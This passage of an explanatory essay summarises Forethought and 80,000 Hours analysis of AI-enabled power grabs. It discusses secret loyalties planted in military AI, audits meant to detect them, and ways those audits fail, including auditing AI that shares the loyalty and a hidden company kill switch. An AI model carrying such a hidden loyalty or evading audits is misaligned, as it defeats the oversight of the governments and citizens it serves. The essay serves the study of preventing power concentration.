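- The AI predicts what a committee or court would decide. If every system deferred to the committee, the committee could take power.
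- The AI judges for itself what a reasonable reading is. Someone might then find a loophole that nobody had expected.

Forethought advises testing systems on an enormous number of strange cases before anyone relies on them. It also tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

Forethought hoped that contracts would help protect such rules, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War has since shown that a government can punish a supplier for keeping its terms. To make an AI system refuse illegal orders, a company would also use the same training that the appeals judges treated as a risk. Legislation would be a safer basis for such rules than contracts.

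Audits for secret loyalties would block a company's hidden route to control of an army or government. Auditors would examine an AI model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its full history of changes. Internal security would make a loyalty harder to insert. Separate teams could control different stages of development, and several people could review all the code. The company could also calculate a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several places. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the model, but it can't reveal a loyalty the model already had.

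Audits could fail if one developer's AI were far more capable than the auditors' AI. If the developer audited itself with its own AI, the auditing systems might share any secret loyalty they were supposed to detect. Audits also don't help against a head of state whose AI systems are openly loyal to him, or against a company that is simply very rich.

Buying military AI from several suppliers would limit what any one of them could do with a secret loyalty. It would also weaken the link from wealth to political power, because a government with alternatives is harder for one company to pressure. But the suppliers have to be independent at every level. If three manufacturers all used the same company's AI to design and run their robots, that company could subvert all three. Even if the suppliers were independent, the third of the army built by one of them might be enough for a coup if the rest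 stood aside, as human troops often have during coups. Having several suppliers also gives no protection if they all build systems that obey the same president.

Sharing access to powerful AI would weaken the links from wealth and political power to information, and make it harder for one group to plan a power grab that nobody else could anticipate. Forethought would share some capabilities more widely than others:

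| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Finding flaws in software | first the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | a company's employees and its auditors |
| Strategy and general analysis | the public where possible, otherwise many independent groups |

Hadshar especially wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI, so that the executive isn't the only branch of government with it. A shortage of computing power could still prevent this. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would at least spread the hardware among more governments.

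### The case for better tools for thinking

In the April 2026 note *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, Hadshar argues for AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. Some would trace a claim to its source or track how reliable that source has been. Others would search public records on journalists' behalf, produce forecasts or help people plan together. Such tools would weaken the links from information to wealth and political power, because it would be harder to take wealth from people who understood their own interests, or to gain power over them.

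Her case depends partly on how democracies decline. She uses a list by Riedl and colleagues of four routes:

- A strong party captures the legislature, as in Hungary, India and Turkey.
- A populist president uses popular votes to override other institutions, as in Venezuela.
- An executive takes power from weak opponents, as in Tunisia and Brazil.
- Elites collude where parties and civil society are weak, as in Indonesia and Guatemala.

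A well-informed public would do most against the first two, which need a majority of voters or legislators.

She also thinks these tools are unusually practical. People can build them without a new law, and some would be useful even if only a few hundred journalists, lawyers and economists adopted them. Finally, most other safeguards need a cooperative government or AI company, so they might all fail together. Suppose two measures each have a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if both depend on the same vote in a legislature.

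That independence is easy to overstate, because a fact-checking tool that runs on a leading company's model depends on that company, which could refuse service or slant the results. Tools built on open models would avoid this but might be less capable. Coordination tools could also help people seize power, since colonels could plot a coup with the same app that citizens use to organise a protest. Hadshar wrote this deliberately optimistic note in half an hour, so it is better read as a reason to fund experiments than as proof that the tools would work.

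### How safeguards could backfire

Government oversight of AI companies might only move the chance to seize power into the hands of officials instead of executives, and audits can have the same effect. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that hides a loyalty to itself in its military systems so that it can switch them off if the government turns on its citizens. An audit that found the loyalty would remove that protection.

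80,000 Hours asked her whom to trust if the choice were unavoidable. She thinks people would disagree about whether they would prefer the American government or Google as dictator of the world. Some would choose Google because they expect it to be more competent, and others would choose the government because it represents people and faces stronger checks. She doesn't think there is a robust answer.

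The choice is less stark if the executive shares oversight with other institutions. When auditors report to the president's officials, legislators from several parties and a court, one faction can't easily exploit what they find. A switch to shut down military systems would also be safer if everyone knew about it and several institutions had to agree to use it than if one company had hidden it.

Publicity about power grabs is a separate danger. If everyone believes that others are about to seize power, even people who would rather not may try to get there first. Detailed research on how to stage a coup with AI could inspire someone to attempt one, and angry writing could make the issue partisan and destroy the broad coalition that prevention needs. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article was originally about AI-enabled coups, but she broadened it, partly because she thought a duller title would start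 fewer fights.

This caution makes it harder to protect epistemic capacity, because people can't coordinate against a danger they have barely heard of. 80,000 Hours suggests concentrating on work that is hard to misuse, such as developing audits, rather than on detailed accounts of how someone might seize power. That seems right for technical methods, but it would be a mistake to apply the same caution to facts about who already has power, which voters need.

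Any safeguard could also fail if a powerful leader removes it. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts. A leader can also lose allies by removing a safeguard, and the removal is harder to justify if the safeguard barely slows anyone's work.

### Would some concentration be safer?

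Concentrated power might reduce other dangers. A single AI developer would have no competitors to race against and less reason to neglect safety, and a single world power would have nobody to fight a major war with. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that if even one technology is both cheap and capable of destroying humanity, spreading powerful AI so that people can defend themselves will help attackers more than defenders. One candidate is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. The essay proposes letting the public use AI through a central system that blocks dangerous requests. The system would help with new medicines, for example, but not with biological weapons.

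The risk of terrorists misusing a dangerous capability is a serious argument against giving everyone access to it, but restricting access doesn't require putting one person in control. Forethought argues that such a capability is safest with several trusted groups who monitor one another. This keeps it from most terrorists without giving one leader sole use of it. For example, one agency could run a biology model while outside auditors read the logs and a legislative committee has the power to suspend it.

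80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become the single power could itself be dangerous, since competitors who expected to lose everything would take greater risks. It thinks domestic regulation, international agreements and technical progress could reduce the other dangers without a dictatorship. But it accepts that there are trade-offs, and it is unsure whether concentration would reduce or increase those dangers overall.

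### Should development stop?

A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* complained that Hadshar's list of solutions left out the best one, a stopgap ban on artificial superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that power could become dangerously concentrated well before superintelligence, so a ban might have to cover artificial general intelligence too, which might require stopping AI development quite soon.

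In her reply, she objects more to where the commenter drew the line than to halting itself. Unlike the other proposals, an early enough halt would keep people's labour valuable and so preserve the checks that depend on it. It would leave today's links between money, media and government in place, but those have not so far produced extreme concentration of power.

A halt would be hard to enforce because somebody would have to monitor large computing centres in every country that has them and decide who could continue for medical or military reasons. A government that exempted its own military laboratories would soon have exclusive access to the best AI, which is among the conditions for a coup that most worry Forethought. A halt would therefore need its own version of the other safeguards, including outside inspectors and public records of who was using how much computing power.
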